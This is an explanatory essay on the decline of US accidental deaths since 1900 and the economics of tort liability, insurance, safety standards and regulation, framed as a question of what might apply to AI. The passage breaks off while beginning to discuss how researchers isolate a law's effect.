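# Lawsuits, insurance, standards and regulation: what reduced accidental deaths, and what would carry over to AI

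## How far have accidental deaths fallen, and what is credited with it?

Accidental deaths are deaths from unintended injuries, such as those caused by falls, fires, drownings, car crashes, poisonings, and machines and rock falls at work. In the United States, the rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by 61 percent between 1900 and 1992, according to the National Safety Council's *Where We've Been*. It has risen since then, largely because of drug overdoses, which official statistics count as accidental poisonings. Deaths at work and in fires fell further, by roughly 90 percent, and most of that improvement has lasted.

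Historians and safety officials have variously credited the fall in accidental deaths to lawsuits, insurance companies, private organisations that write safety standards, and government inspectors. Rising incomes and better technology would have saved many lives under any legal regime. How much each contributed matters now because the first four are also candidates for limiting harm from AI systems. A mechanism that worked on steam boilers or factory machines may have relied on conditions that AI does not share.

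### The record since 1900

The longest American series comes from the National Safety Council, which companies founded in 1913 to pool information about accidents. Its *Standardized Rates* put the age-adjusted rate of accidental death at 99.4 per 100,000 people in 1903 and 52.1 in 2024. Age adjustment recalculates each year's rate as if the population had the age mix of 2000. This matters because old people die of falls far more often than young people, and the share of the population over 65 rose from 4.3 percent in 1910 to 18 percent in 2024.

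The crude accidental death rate (deaths divided by population) fell by only 1 percent between 1903 and 1936, according to the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause*. But cars arrived in those years, and motor vehicle deaths rose from 1.8 per 100,000 people in 1910 to 26.7 in 1930, according to the federal figures in *Death Rates by Cause of Death, 1900–2001*. Time (1937) reported 111,000 accidental deaths in 1936 among 129 million people, or 86 per 100,000. Subtracting about 27 for cars leaves 59, compared with roughly 87 in 1903, when hardly anyone drove. The rate of other accidental deaths had therefore fallen by about a third before the Second World War. This estimate is rough because the federal tables before 1933 covered only the "death registration area", not the whole country, as explained in *Leading Causes of Death, 1900-1998* from the CDC, the federal public health agency.

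After that, the overall rate fell in two long stretches. From 1944 to the early 1960s, the age-adjusted rate fell 36 percent. Road deaths then pushed it up for about a decade. Between 1973 and 1992, the crude rate fell 38 percent to 34.0, the lowest on record.

Deaths at work fell much more steeply. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* reports 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data, and a fall from 37 in 1933 to 4 in 1997, using National Safety Council data. The CDC estimates that another 40,000 workers would have died in 1997 if they had faced the risks of 1933. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* gives a rate of 3.3 for 2013, and the National Safety Council describes the rate since 2010 as stable. Some of the national fall came from people leaving mines and farms for shops and offices,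 but the dangerous jobs became safer too. Deaths in mining fell from 329 per 100,000 miners a year in 1911–1915 to 25 in 1996–1997.

The figures for workplace deaths need some care. DeBlois, who headed safety engineering at an insurers' bureau, concluded in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?* that American statistics were too poor to answer the question. In 1992, a full count of workplace deaths replaced the National Safety Council's estimates, and the series that joins the two falls by 62 percent between 1980 and 1995, from 13.0 to 4.9. Death certificates, which the CDC compiled separately, show a fall of 43 percent over the same years, from 7.5 to 4.3. The decline is not in doubt, but the 90 percent figure that writers often quote for 1933 to 1997 is probably too high.

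Babrauskas (2020), in *Fire Safety*, fitted a curve to a century of fire death data from the National Safety Council and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire codes. On that curve, the death rate fell from 9.13 per 100,000 in 1913 to 1.04 in 2018. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* cites an NFPA estimate of 3,920 civilian deaths in 2024, which works out to 1.15 per 100,000. A narrower count in the Council's *Age and Cause*, covering accidental deaths from fire, flames or smoke, gives a rate of 0.93.

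Deaths at home are the hardest to track. *Home Accident Deaths Number 35,000 in 1948*, a 1949 newspaper report, attributed more than half of that year's deaths to falls. In a population of about 147 million, 35,000 deaths is a rate of about 24 per 100,000. Lazzara's *Safeguarding*, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gives a rate of a little over 10 for 1999. The National Safety Council reports that home death rates fell from the 1920s through the 1980s and have risen since 1992.

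| Deaths per 100,000 people per year | Early | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents, age-adjusted | 99.4 (1903) | about 34 (1992) | 52.1 (2024) |
| All accidents, crude | 86 (1936) | 34.0 (1992) | 58.1 (2024) |
| At work, per 100,000 workers | 61 (1913) | 18.0 (1970) | 3.3 (2013) |
| Fire | 9.1 (1913) | about 2.9 (1980) | 0.93 or 1.15 (2024) |
| At home | about 24 (1948) | | just over 10 (1999) |
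| Motor vehicles | 1.8 (1910) | 26.9 (1970) | 15.4 (2001) |

Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* finds a striking improvement in work safety in all the advanced countries, though Britain started with much lower death rates than the United States. In 1900–1904, accidents killed 128 of every 100,000 British coal mine workers a year, down from 161 a decade earlier. In American soft-coal mines the rate was 353, up from 252. The death rate for British train crews fell from 426 in 1889 to 221 in 1901, and for American crews from 852 to 735. Aldrich attributes part of the gap to geography. American coal lay near the surface, so companies dug it out cheaply with a great deal of blasting, and American railways were long and lightly used, so they economised on track and signals. He attributes another part to American law, under which a worker's death cost the employer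 little.

### The rise since 1992

The crude rate of accidental death was 71 percent higher in 2024 than at its low in 1992. After adjusting for the aging of the population, the rise is 54 percent.

Most of the remaining rise comes from overdoses. Accidental poisoning killed 75,761 people in 2024, or 22.3 per 100,000, according to the CDC's *Accidents or Unintentional Injuries*. Without those deaths, the 2024 rate would have been 35.8, barely above the 1992 rate of 34.0, which itself included some poisonings. Between 2002 and 2024, the overall rate rose from 37.0 to 58.1 and the poisoning rate from 6.1 to 22.3, so poisoning accounts for about three-quarters of the rise. The other large contributor the National Safety Council names is falls among older people. Together, poisonings and falls explain why the home overtook the road in 2005 as the place where most accidental deaths happen, a change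 documented in the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Sector*.

Deaths from other hazards generally kept falling until about 2010. Since then, the workplace death rate has been flat, and road deaths jumped in 2020 and 2021 before easing. Fire deaths in 2024 were 37 percent above their 2012 low. *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed* reports that the U.S. fire death rate rose from 0.96 to 1.13 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2021, for reasons that are poorly understood.

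The total is now falling again. The National Safety Council counted 197,446 accidental deaths in 2024, 11 percent fewer than the year before. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 184,265 for 2025, or about 54 per 100,000. The final number will probably be higher because reports of injury deaths arrive late.

There is a case for leaving out overdoses when judging liability law. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) excludes them because they seldom lead to lawsuits. A rise in overdose deaths is therefore poor evidence that the law has stopped protecting people from dangerous machines or products.

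### Four mechanisms and their terms

Carvell and colleagues define a tort as an act that causes injury and for which the injured person may sue for damages. Tort liability is the duty to pay those damages. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm regardless of how much care they took. Product liability is the branch of tort law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. All of these should save lives in the same way, by giving companies that expect to pay for injuries a reason to spend money on preventing them.

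Under workers' compensation, the employer pays set benefits for any injury at work, regardless of fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue. It was introduced because negligence law had served injured workers badly. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had been partly at fault, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the danger was a known part of the job. Aldrich reports that in surveys from around 1900, only about half of the families of fatally injured workers recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. Compensation should save lives because every injury costs the employer money, including those that no jury would have blamed on anyone.

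Insurance is the second mechanism. Insurers pay for accidents in return for a premium, and they can save lives by charging careless customers more, inspecting their premises, or refusing to cover them.

A standards body is a private organisation that writes technical safety standards or tests products against them. The best-known American example is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers backed in its early years. In theory, a standards body saves lives by working out a safe design once, so that buyers, insurers and city officials can all insist on it. Direct regulation means government safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt and are backed by inspections and penalties. It should save lives by forcing firms to take precautions when the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade them to.

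Lawsuits, insurance, standards and regulation overlap in practice, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, needed rules in 1971, it adopted existing private standards and gave them the force of law, according to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*.

### Which declines came before which laws

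| Year | What arrived in the United States | Death rates per 100,000 around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1752 | First lasting fire insurer, in Philadelphia | No national figures |
| 1866 | Hartford Steam Boiler, which insures and inspects boilers | No national figures |
| 1877 | First state factory inspection law, in Massachusetts | No national figures |
| 1893 | Federal law requiring air brakes and automatic couplers on trains | Train crews: 852 in 1889, 645 in 1895 |
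| 1894–1896 | Underwriters Laboratories and the NFPA | Fire series begins only in 1913 |
| 1911–1921 | Workers' compensation laws in 44 states | Work: 61 in 1913 |
| 1963–1965 | Strict product liability | All accidents: rising, with road deaths |
| 1966 | Federal safety standards for cars | Motor vehicles: 26.9 in 1970 |
| 1969–1970 | Federal coal mine safety act; OSHA | Work: 18.0 in 1970 |
| 1972 | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Fire: about 2.9 by 1980 |

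The workplace death rate had fallen a long way before OSHA existed. By the National Safety Council's figures, it halved between 1933 and 1970, a decline of about 2 percent a year, and halved again between 1970 and 1990, at about 3.5 percent a year. The faster decline after 1970 is consistent with OSHA having helped, but also with workers moving out of dangerous trades faster.

Strict product liability, which many accounts credit with making products safer, came too late to explain the fall in accidental deaths from 1944 to the early 1960s. That fall was about as large as the one after 1973. The California Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in 1963, and the American Law Institute, an influential private body of lawyers and judges, endorsed it in 1965. The federal agencies created from 1966 to 1972 also came too late to explain the earlier fall.

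The statistics start too late to test most early laws. Nine states had factory inspectors by 1890, according to the Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, but nobody has national death rates for factories before and after. Aldrich thinks most of the early commissions had too few staff and too little power to matter. Railways are an exception, with figures from before and after the 1893 law. Deaths from coupling cars fell from 173 per 100,000 trainmen in 1889 to 78 in 1901, though the companies had begun to fit the new equipment after 1888 because it also raised productivity. In Britain, the death rate among train crews was already falling before Parliament passed a workers' compensation act in 1897.

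### Who credits what

Aldrich gives most weight to the cost of accidents. In his account, compensation laws and tighter employers' liability made large firms take an interest in safety, and this began the long decline in work accidents. The timing fits, since deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, which relies heavily on Aldrich's research, goes further and treats the change in liability as the key reform. Aldrich also allows for other causes, including electric power and a steadier workforce with fewer new hires, who got hurt most often.

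The CDC credits the fall in deaths to unions, managers, researchers, state authorities and federal agencies, including its own research institute, but acknowledges that the data link a fall to a particular measure only in some cases. Coal mining is one of its stronger examples. The fatality rate there was about half as high in 1971–1975 as in 1966–1970, and the federal act dates from 1969. The National Safety Council makes a similar argument about cars and the 1966 law, though it notes elsewhere that road deaths also rise and fall with the economy.

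People who write about fire safety hardly mention the courts. Babrauskas says that statistics cannot identify the causes of the decline, and draws on professional experience to credit central heating in place of kerosene heaters, building codes, better schooling, better fire departments, cheap smoke detectors and less smoking. TheBigRedGuide reports that the NFPA credits government responsibility, up-to-date codes and an informed public. The NFPA has expertise, but it also has an interest in crediting codes because it writes many of them.

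National trends cannot show whether any of these accounts is right, because too much changed at once. Laws that took effect in different places at different times offer a better test. Forty-four states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921, but not all in the same year, so economists can compare deaths in states that already had the law with deaths in states that did not yet have it.

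## When should lawsuits reduce accidents, and when are rules needed?

The prediction that liability makes people more careful comes from a body of theory that grew rapidly after the legal scholar Guido Calabresi published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970. Calabresi thought accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. On this view, some accidents should be accepted because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. Later writers worked out when lawsuits should reduce accidents and when government rules should do better.

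### The Hand formula

A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, which is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. American lawyers call this test the Hand formula, after Learned Hand, a federal judge who used a version of it in a 1947 decision about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) writes the condition as x < (p − p′)h, where x is the cost of the precaution, p and p′ are the probabilities of an accident without and with it, and h is the harm.

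Suppose a factory can install a safety system for $60,000 a year, and the system cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $150,000 a year to $50,000, so the system prevents $100,000 of harm for $60,000, and the factory should install it. Hand's own version multiplied the loss by the whole probability of the accident, without subtracting the risk that remains after the precaution. Taken literally, it would justify spending $140,000 a year on a system that prevents only $100,000 of harm.

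Both main liability rules should lead the firm to install the system. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, so it expects to spend $150,000 a year without the system and $110,000 with it. Under negligence, a court that applies the Hand formula will make the firm pay for accidents only if it did not install the system, so the firm expects to spend $150,000 a year without the system and $60,000 with it.

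Courts need less information under strict liability because they only have to measure the harm. In a negligence case, they must also estimate what the precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped. As Shavell points out, this means negligence law does little to encourage precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror.

### When injurers expect to pay too little

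These results assume that the firm pays in full for the harm it does. If only half of the victims sue, an accident costs the firm $2.5 million. Under strict liability, the system then saves the firm $50,000 a year in damages, which is less than its price, so the firm doesn't buy it.

Victims may have good reasons not to sue. They may not know what made them ill, or the harm to each of them may be smaller than the legal bill. Shavell gives the example of a certain harm of $100 that a $1 precaution would almost eliminate. If suing costs the victim $200, nobody sues and nobody takes the precaution, even though the threat of a suit would have prevented almost all of the harm at little cost. According to a Hoover Institution essay on liability law, only one in fifteen patients injured by medical negligence receives compensation. At that rate, a factory that caused $150,000 of harm a year by going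 without a safety system would expect to pay only $10,000 of it.

A firm may also have too little money to pay. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses how it will behave. A firm with $2 million in assets loses $2 million whether it causes a $5 million accident or a $50 million one. Under strict liability, the safety system saves this firm $40,000 a year, which is less than the system costs, so the firm does not install it. The firm would need more than $3 million in assets for the system to pay for itself.

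The incentive is stronger under negligence, because a careful firm escapes liability instead of just having fewer accidents to pay for. The firm that is sued only half the time saves $75,000 by installing the system, so it installs it. The firm with $2 million breaks even. This stronger incentive depends on courts judging care correctly, but the Hoover Institution essay reports that five-sixths of the medical injury cases that receive compensation show no evidence of negligence. A firm that expects to pay even when it has been careful gains less from being careful.

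The two problems are also worse in combination. Under strict liability, a firm with $4 million would install the system if a lawsuit were certain to follow an accident, and a rich firm would install it if the chance of a lawsuit were 70 percent. But a firm with $4 million and a 70 percent chance of a lawsuit would not install it, because doing so would save the firm only $56,000.

Shavell considers several remedies. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out some firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. A chemical plant with an expected loss of $100,000 might be worth running even if its owner does not have $2 million. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or an employer, which helps if that party has money and can control the risk. Prosecutors can threaten managers with prison. A tax equal to the expected harm would also work in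 principle. The factory with $2 million could never pay $5 million at once, but it could pay a tax of $150,000 a year without the system or $50,000 with it. To set the tax, however, officials would have to estimate the risk before any accident had happened.

### Insurance and moral hazard

Liability insurance can either remove the incentive to take care or restore it. If the insurer pays the full cost of any accident and charges the factory the same premium with or without the safety system, the factory saves nothing by installing it, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer can check for the system, it can charge $150,000 without it and $50,000 with it. Installing the system then saves the factory $100,000 in premiums, so the factory installs it. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to tie premiums to equipment, which they can inspect, than to behaviour, such as how well a company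 trains its operators.

The firm installs the system only if doing so saves it more than $60,000 a year:

| The firm's position | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in full | $100,000: installs | $150,000: installs |
| Half of victims sue | $50,000: does not | $75,000: installs |
| Assets of $2 million, no insurance | $40,000: does not | $60,000: breaks even |
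| Full insurance, flat premium | $0: does not | $0: does not |
| Full insurance, premium tracks the precaution | $100,000: installs | $150,000: installs |

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. A firm with $2 million that buys $5 million of cover spends three-fifths of the premium on losses it would never have to pay. Compulsory insurance makes such firms buy cover anyway, and it discourages firms from entering a dangerous business unless they can afford the premium. But it can also make firms less careful. An uninsured firm with $4 million installs the system because doing so saves it $80,000. If the law forces the firm to buy full cover at a flat premium, installing the system saves it nothing, so it no longer does so.

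Much of the theory therefore depends on how insurers actually set premiums. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, cites a federal study which found that American insurers in the 1970s rarely based a manufacturer's liability premium on the risk of its products. Geistfeld thinks later changes in the insurance market restored much of the incentive to reduce risk.

### How much of a dangerous activity takes place

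Even when its owner takes proper care, a factory has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, which means $50,000 of expected harm. The owner pays for that harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence because the owner took proper care.

The liability rule affects how many factories open. Consider a factory that would earn $80,000 a year before paying for safety or damages. Under negligence, its owner spends $60,000 a year on the safety system, keeps $20,000 and opens for business. But the factory still causes $50,000 a year of expected harm to other people, so it leaves society $30,000 a year worse off. Under strict liability, the owner would bear that loss and would not open. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first developed the argument that negligence can produce the right amount of care and still leave too much of the activity. Similarly,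 a careful driver who causes an accident pays nothing under negligence, and so does not weigh the expected harm from an extra trip when deciding whether to make it.

Under strict liability, pedestrians who can expect full compensation have less financial reason to avoid walking along busy roads, although a rule that denies damages to careless victims can still lead them to look before crossing. Neither negligence nor strict liability gives both injurers and victims the right incentive to limit how much risky activity they do. Strict liability is the better choice when limiting injurers' activity matters more than limiting victims', which helps explain why American courts apply it to the use of explosives.

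Safety regulation usually has the same weakness as negligence liability. An inspector who makes a factory install a safety system does not charge the factory for the accidents that still happen.

### Lawsuits or rules?

Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between lawsuits and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

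Liability often works better than rules because firms often know their own risks better than regulators do. A rule that every factory must install the $60,000 system helps where an accident would do $5 million of harm. Where an accident would do only $1 million, the system prevents $20,000 of harm a year and wastes $40,000. Where an accident would do $20 million, the owner ought perhaps to do much more, but the rule does not require it. A firm that knows its own risks and expects to pay for the harm would adjust its precautions to fit. In other cases regulators know more, particularly when judging a risk takes medical or ecological expertise that a single firm lacks.

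The case for regulation is stronger when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. A rule applies to the factory with $2 million just as it does to a rich one, if someone enforces it. Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the examples of hotel fires and collapsing dams, which can do more damage than their owners could pay for, and cancers that nobody can trace to a particular workplace.

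Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit factories that would never have had an accident. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. The Hoover Institution essay gives a lower figure for injuries in car accidents. The private parties' legal and other transaction costs took 33 percent of total spending, or about 50 cents for every remaining dollar.

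Shavell concludes that using both lawsuits and regulation is often best. If regulation is the only safeguard, lowering the standard reduces care at every firm that was just meeting it. If firms also face lawsuits, the more dangerous ones will take more care than a low standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard without losing much safety, and spare less dangerous firms needless costs. The standard still sets a minimum for firms that the threat of lawsuits does not influence.

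In a numerical example from the 1983 model, potential injurers would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each of them to spend $86.12 on care. If they also face lawsuits, and have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only those who would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit leads everyone else to spend more than it requires. With $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability is too weak to help, and the best standard returns to $86.12. If everyone can pay for the harm they do and every victim sues, regulation adds nothing.

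The case for using lawsuits and rules together looks weaker if courts make many mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from starting up and innovating. They would free firms that comply with safety rules from liability in some cases and only reduce what they pay in others. Under American law, by contrast, firms that comply with regulations can generally still lose in court. Whether compliance should limit liability depends largely on whether the regulator's standard is good enough to replace the incentive the lawsuit would have provided.

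### How lawsuits and rules reinforce each other

Lawsuits and regulation can also strengthen each other. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a victim can establish negligence by showing that the injurer broke a safety law. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, notes that this is routine in car accident cases. Courts often accept the breach of a private industry standard as evidence of negligence, but usually not as conclusive proof.

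A written rule can therefore make lawsuits a stronger threat. Suppose that a third of the factory's victims can prove negligence without a rule. The firm then expects to pay $50,000 a year if it doesn't install the system, so it doesn't. If a regulation requiring the system allows half of the victims to win, the expected payment rises to $75,000 and the firm installs it, even if no inspector ever visits. Insurers can give people a further reason to obey rules, since a driver who gets a ticket may pay a higher premium afterwards.

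Courts also influence regulators. Lawyers can uncover what a company knew about a danger but did not disclose, and the publicity can prompt regulators to act or customers to stop buying. When a regulation follows a lawsuit and then makes later lawsuits easier to win, part of its effect comes from the courts.

### Do people respond to the threat of a lawsuit?

Many legal scholars doubt that people and firms behave as the theory predicts. Schwartz, a law professor, divides their objections into two groups.

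Even without liability, people may be careful because they think it wrong to endanger others, are at risk themselves, or have to obey regulations. Sellers may also fear losing customers. Some critics argue that these reasons make liability unnecessary. Geistfeld shows that if buyers knew the risks exactly and bore the cost of their injuries, they would pay for every worthwhile safety feature, and liability would add nothing. But buyers rarely know that much. If a defect doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, customers could use the product for years without noticing.

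Critics also argue that liability does not work because insurance shields the injurer, many accidents come from momentary lapses that no threat of a lawsuit could prevent, and people do not know the law or ignore small chances of a large loss.

Schwartz replies that each objection is strong in some settings and weak in others. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash, but a manufacturer is in no danger from its own product. Most doctors have insurance that takes no account of their record, whereas Ford and the City of Los Angeles insured themselves. Lapses are hard to deter in an individual, but an organisation can set up checks to catch them. Hospitals, for example, responded to lawsuits over surgical tools left inside patients by making nurses count the instruments and needles. These replies are generally more convincing for large organisations than for individuals.

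Schwartz then distinguishes two claims about deterrence. The strong claim is that liability changes behaviour as thoroughly and precisely as economic models predict. In the factory example, firms would install the system if it saved them $61,000 but not if it saved them $59,000. The moderate claim is that liability prevents a meaningful number of injuries, but far fewer than the models predict. More firms would install the system if they expected to pay more, though some would miscalculate and others would not do the calculation at all.

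Schwartz thinks both sides of the debate have confused these claims. The critics John Fleming and Stephen Sugarman had good arguments against strong deterrence but wrongly concluded that liability deters hardly anyone. The economists William Landes and Richard Posner cited evidence of moderate deterrence, but their models depend on strong deterrence. After reviewing studies of workplaces, roads, hospitals and products, Schwartz rejects the strong claim and accepts the moderate one. He tentatively concludes that even moderate deterrence is worth having in medicine and on the roads, but doubts that fine-tuning liability rules makes much difference.

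If Schwartz is right, the theory is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Firms with more to lose should take more care, but a sharp change in behaviour at exactly $3 million in assets is unlikely. A large number of careless injuries doesn't prove that liability has failed, because there might have been even more without it.

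## How much would deaths have fallen without any change in law?

To judge whether a law saved lives, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without it. The other main causes of the fall in deaths are rising incomes, machines that took over dangerous tasks, the move out of mines and farms, and better treatment of injuries. The best evidence is on deaths at work, and it suggests that these causes account for a large part of the fall, though nobody has a reliable figure for their combined effect.

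### Rising incomes and the price of danger

Richer people will usually pay more to avoid being killed. At work, they can do this by turning down dangerous jobs, so employers have to offer extra pay to fill them. Econlib's *Job Safety*, by the economist Kip Viscusi, reports that American blue-collar workers who faced a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year earned an extra $300 to $500 a year for it. Ten thousand such workers would receive $3 million to $5 million for one expected death, a sum that economists call the value of a statistical life. This extra pay gives employers a reason to improve safety, since a firm with 1,000 such workers could save $300,000 to $500,000 a year by removing the risk. Viscusi estimates that these premiums totaled $120 billion in 1990, while OSHA's fines had averaged less than $10 million a year for most of its existence.

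*Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) tracked the wage premium for dangerous work. For each census from 1940 to 1980, it compared the wages of men in more and less deadly industries, allowing for differences in age, education, race and state. The implied value of a life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Jobs became much safer over the same years. If employers had improved safety only because it had become cheaper to provide, the premium should have shrunk. It grew, so Costa and Kahn conclude that workers' demand for safety had risen. They estimate that when national income per person rises by 10 percent, the value of a life rises by 15 to 17 percent.

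That estimate comes from only five census years, and other things that grew steadily between 1940 and 1980 might fit almost as well. The premiums are also uncertain. Costa and Kahn cannot rule out a premium of zero in 1960, and one of their 1980 estimates fell by about a quarter when they allowed for non-fatal injuries. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) reports 1,025 estimates of the value of a life, of which the lowest 5 percent are below −$1.7 million and the highest 5 percent are above $35 million. The negative values, which imply that workers accept lower pay for more danger, probably arise because skilled workers get both better pay and safer jobs, and the data do not fully capture skill. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) explains that following the same workers over time reduced this problem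 but exposed others.

Customers pay for safety too. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study that compared how much air bags raised car prices with how many lives the air bags were expected to save. It estimated that buyers paid $10.5 million per expected life saved, in 2015 dollars.

Even with a precise price, economists could not tell how many lives higher incomes saved without knowing how much safety firms added as the price rose. Viscusi points out that disposable income per person tripled between 1933 and 1970 while the workplace death rate halved. But unions were strong in the 1940s and 1950s, and states were raising workers' compensation payments. Costa and Kahn list both among the possible causes of the fall.

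Comparisons between countries also suggest that income is not the only cause of differences in work deaths. *Disparities in Unintentional Occupational Injury Mortality* gives 3.1 work injury deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries in 2016 and 7.0 in the rest. But the United States is richer than Britain, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* puts the American rate at six times the British one and finds that the mix of industries cannot explain the difference. *Reflections on Robens* (Spence, 2022) indicates that British statistics leave out road accidents, which may explain part of the gap.

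### Machines and medicine

Injury rates in American manufacturing fell by 38 percent between 1926 and 1939. Aldrich credits both company safety programmes and changes that firms made largely for other reasons. Electricity improved factory lighting and made it less dangerous to carry power to the machines. Coal companies shifted from underground mines to safer strip mines. Aldrich does not estimate how much each change contributed.

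Machines have continued to take over hazardous work. *Temporal trends in occupational injuries treated in US emergency departments, 2012–2019* cites evidence that injury rates at logging companies fell significantly after they switched from chainsaws to mechanised harvesting. It also cites a study in which a one-standard-deviation increase in automation, roughly a typical difference, was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers. That is a large effect, since fewer than 6 in 100 American workers suffered an injury in 2001, according to the Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* (2003). However, firms that automate may also manage safety better in other ways.

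Better emergency medicine probably explains less of the recent fall. Loomis, Richardson and colleagues (2004), in *Deindustrialisation and the long term decline in fatal occupational injuries*, cite a 1982 study finding that more than two-thirds of workers who die of injuries are dead at the scene or on arrival at hospital. Even if doctors had learned to save all the others, deaths would have fallen by less than a third, whereas the death rate fell by 45 percent between 1980 and 1996. Medicine may have contributed more in earlier decades. By 1982, doctors were already saving some patients who would once have died in hospital, which would have raised the proportion of deaths that occurred before reaching hospital.

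### The move to safer jobs

Estimates of how much of the fall came from people moving to safer industries depend on the method used. Suppose 40 percent of workers are in a sector with 100 deaths per 100,000 workers a year and 60 percent are in a sector with 10. The overall rate is 46. Later, only 15 percent work in the dangerous sector, and the two death rates have dropped to 40 and 5, so the overall rate is 10.25.

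| | Dangerous sector | Safer sector | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% × 100 | 60% × 10 | 46 |
| Only the shares change | 15% × 100 | 85% × 10 | 23.5 |
| Only the rates change | 40% × 40 | 60% × 5 | 19 |
| Both change | 15% × 40 | 85% × 5 | 10.25 |

The overall death rate falls by 35.75, from 46 to 10.25. If workers change sectors first, the job shifts lower the rate from 46 to 23.5, which is 63 percent of the fall. If the death rates within sectors change first, they lower the overall rate to 19, and job shifts account for only the last 8.75, or 24 percent. The answers differ because moving a worker out of the dangerous sector prevents more deaths while that sector is still very dangerous. Neither order is more correct, and averaging the two to get 44 percent is only a convention.

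This problem affects any claim that "X caused Y percent" of a fall when one cause changes how much another can achieve. In the example, job shifts alone would have produced 63 percent of the fall, and safer workplaces alone would have produced 76 percent. An advocate of either cause could quote its larger figure without making an arithmetic error. The same problem arises when a law makes a machine safer and rising incomes lead workers to avoid it. The percentage has a clear meaning only if whoever calculated it explains what they held fixed, and at what level.

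Loomis and colleagues used American death certificates to estimate how much job shifts among 45 industries reduced accidental deaths at work. Between 1980 and 1996, the death rate fell from 5.48 to 2.99 per 100,000. With the death rates of 1996 but the job mix of 1980, it would have been 3.41. Job shifts therefore account for 0.42 of the 2.49 fall, or 17 percent. Loomis and colleagues give 10 to 15 percent because they measure how much the adjustment changes the ratio of the 1996 rate to the 1980 rate, not its share of the fall.

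This calculation changes the rates first, which is the order that gave job shifts less credit in the example. Loomis and colleagues fitted trends in which the gap in death rates between shrinking industries and the rest narrowed from 4.5 to about 3.2 per 100,000. Changing the shares first would use the earlier, wider gap, so it would probably give job shifts somewhat more credit.

Davies and Jones (2005), in *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, found that reported non-fatal injury rates in Britain fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Changes in people's occupations alone would have reduced them by about 20 percent, or some 60 percent of the fall.

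| Study | Country and period | What it counts | How it sorts workers | Share of fall from job shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn | US, 1940–1980 | Deaths | By industry | −4% to 18% |
| Loomis and colleagues | US, 1980–1996 | Deaths | By industry | 17% |
| Boston Fed | US, 1973–2001 | Injuries and illnesses | By industry | About 10% |
| Davies and Jones | Britain, 1986–2003 | Non-fatal injuries | By occupation | About 60% |

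The British figure is probably so much higher because it was calculated by occupation. Kniesner and Viscusi report that clerical workers in American mining die at a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, while labourers and helpers die at 1.8 times the mining average. If a mining company replaces labourers with machines and office staff, the lower death rate counts as safer mining in a calculation by industry, but as a job shift in a calculation by occupation. The underlying cause may be new machinery either way.

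Costa and Kahn left out farming and transport, so their figure doesn't include the effect of workers leaving farms. In the industries they cover, about 90 percent of the decline came before 1960, a decade before Congress created OSHA.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a law

The simplest method is to check whether deaths fell faster after the law than before, a change known as a trend break. The legal scholar George Priest used trends this way to question the effect of product liability.

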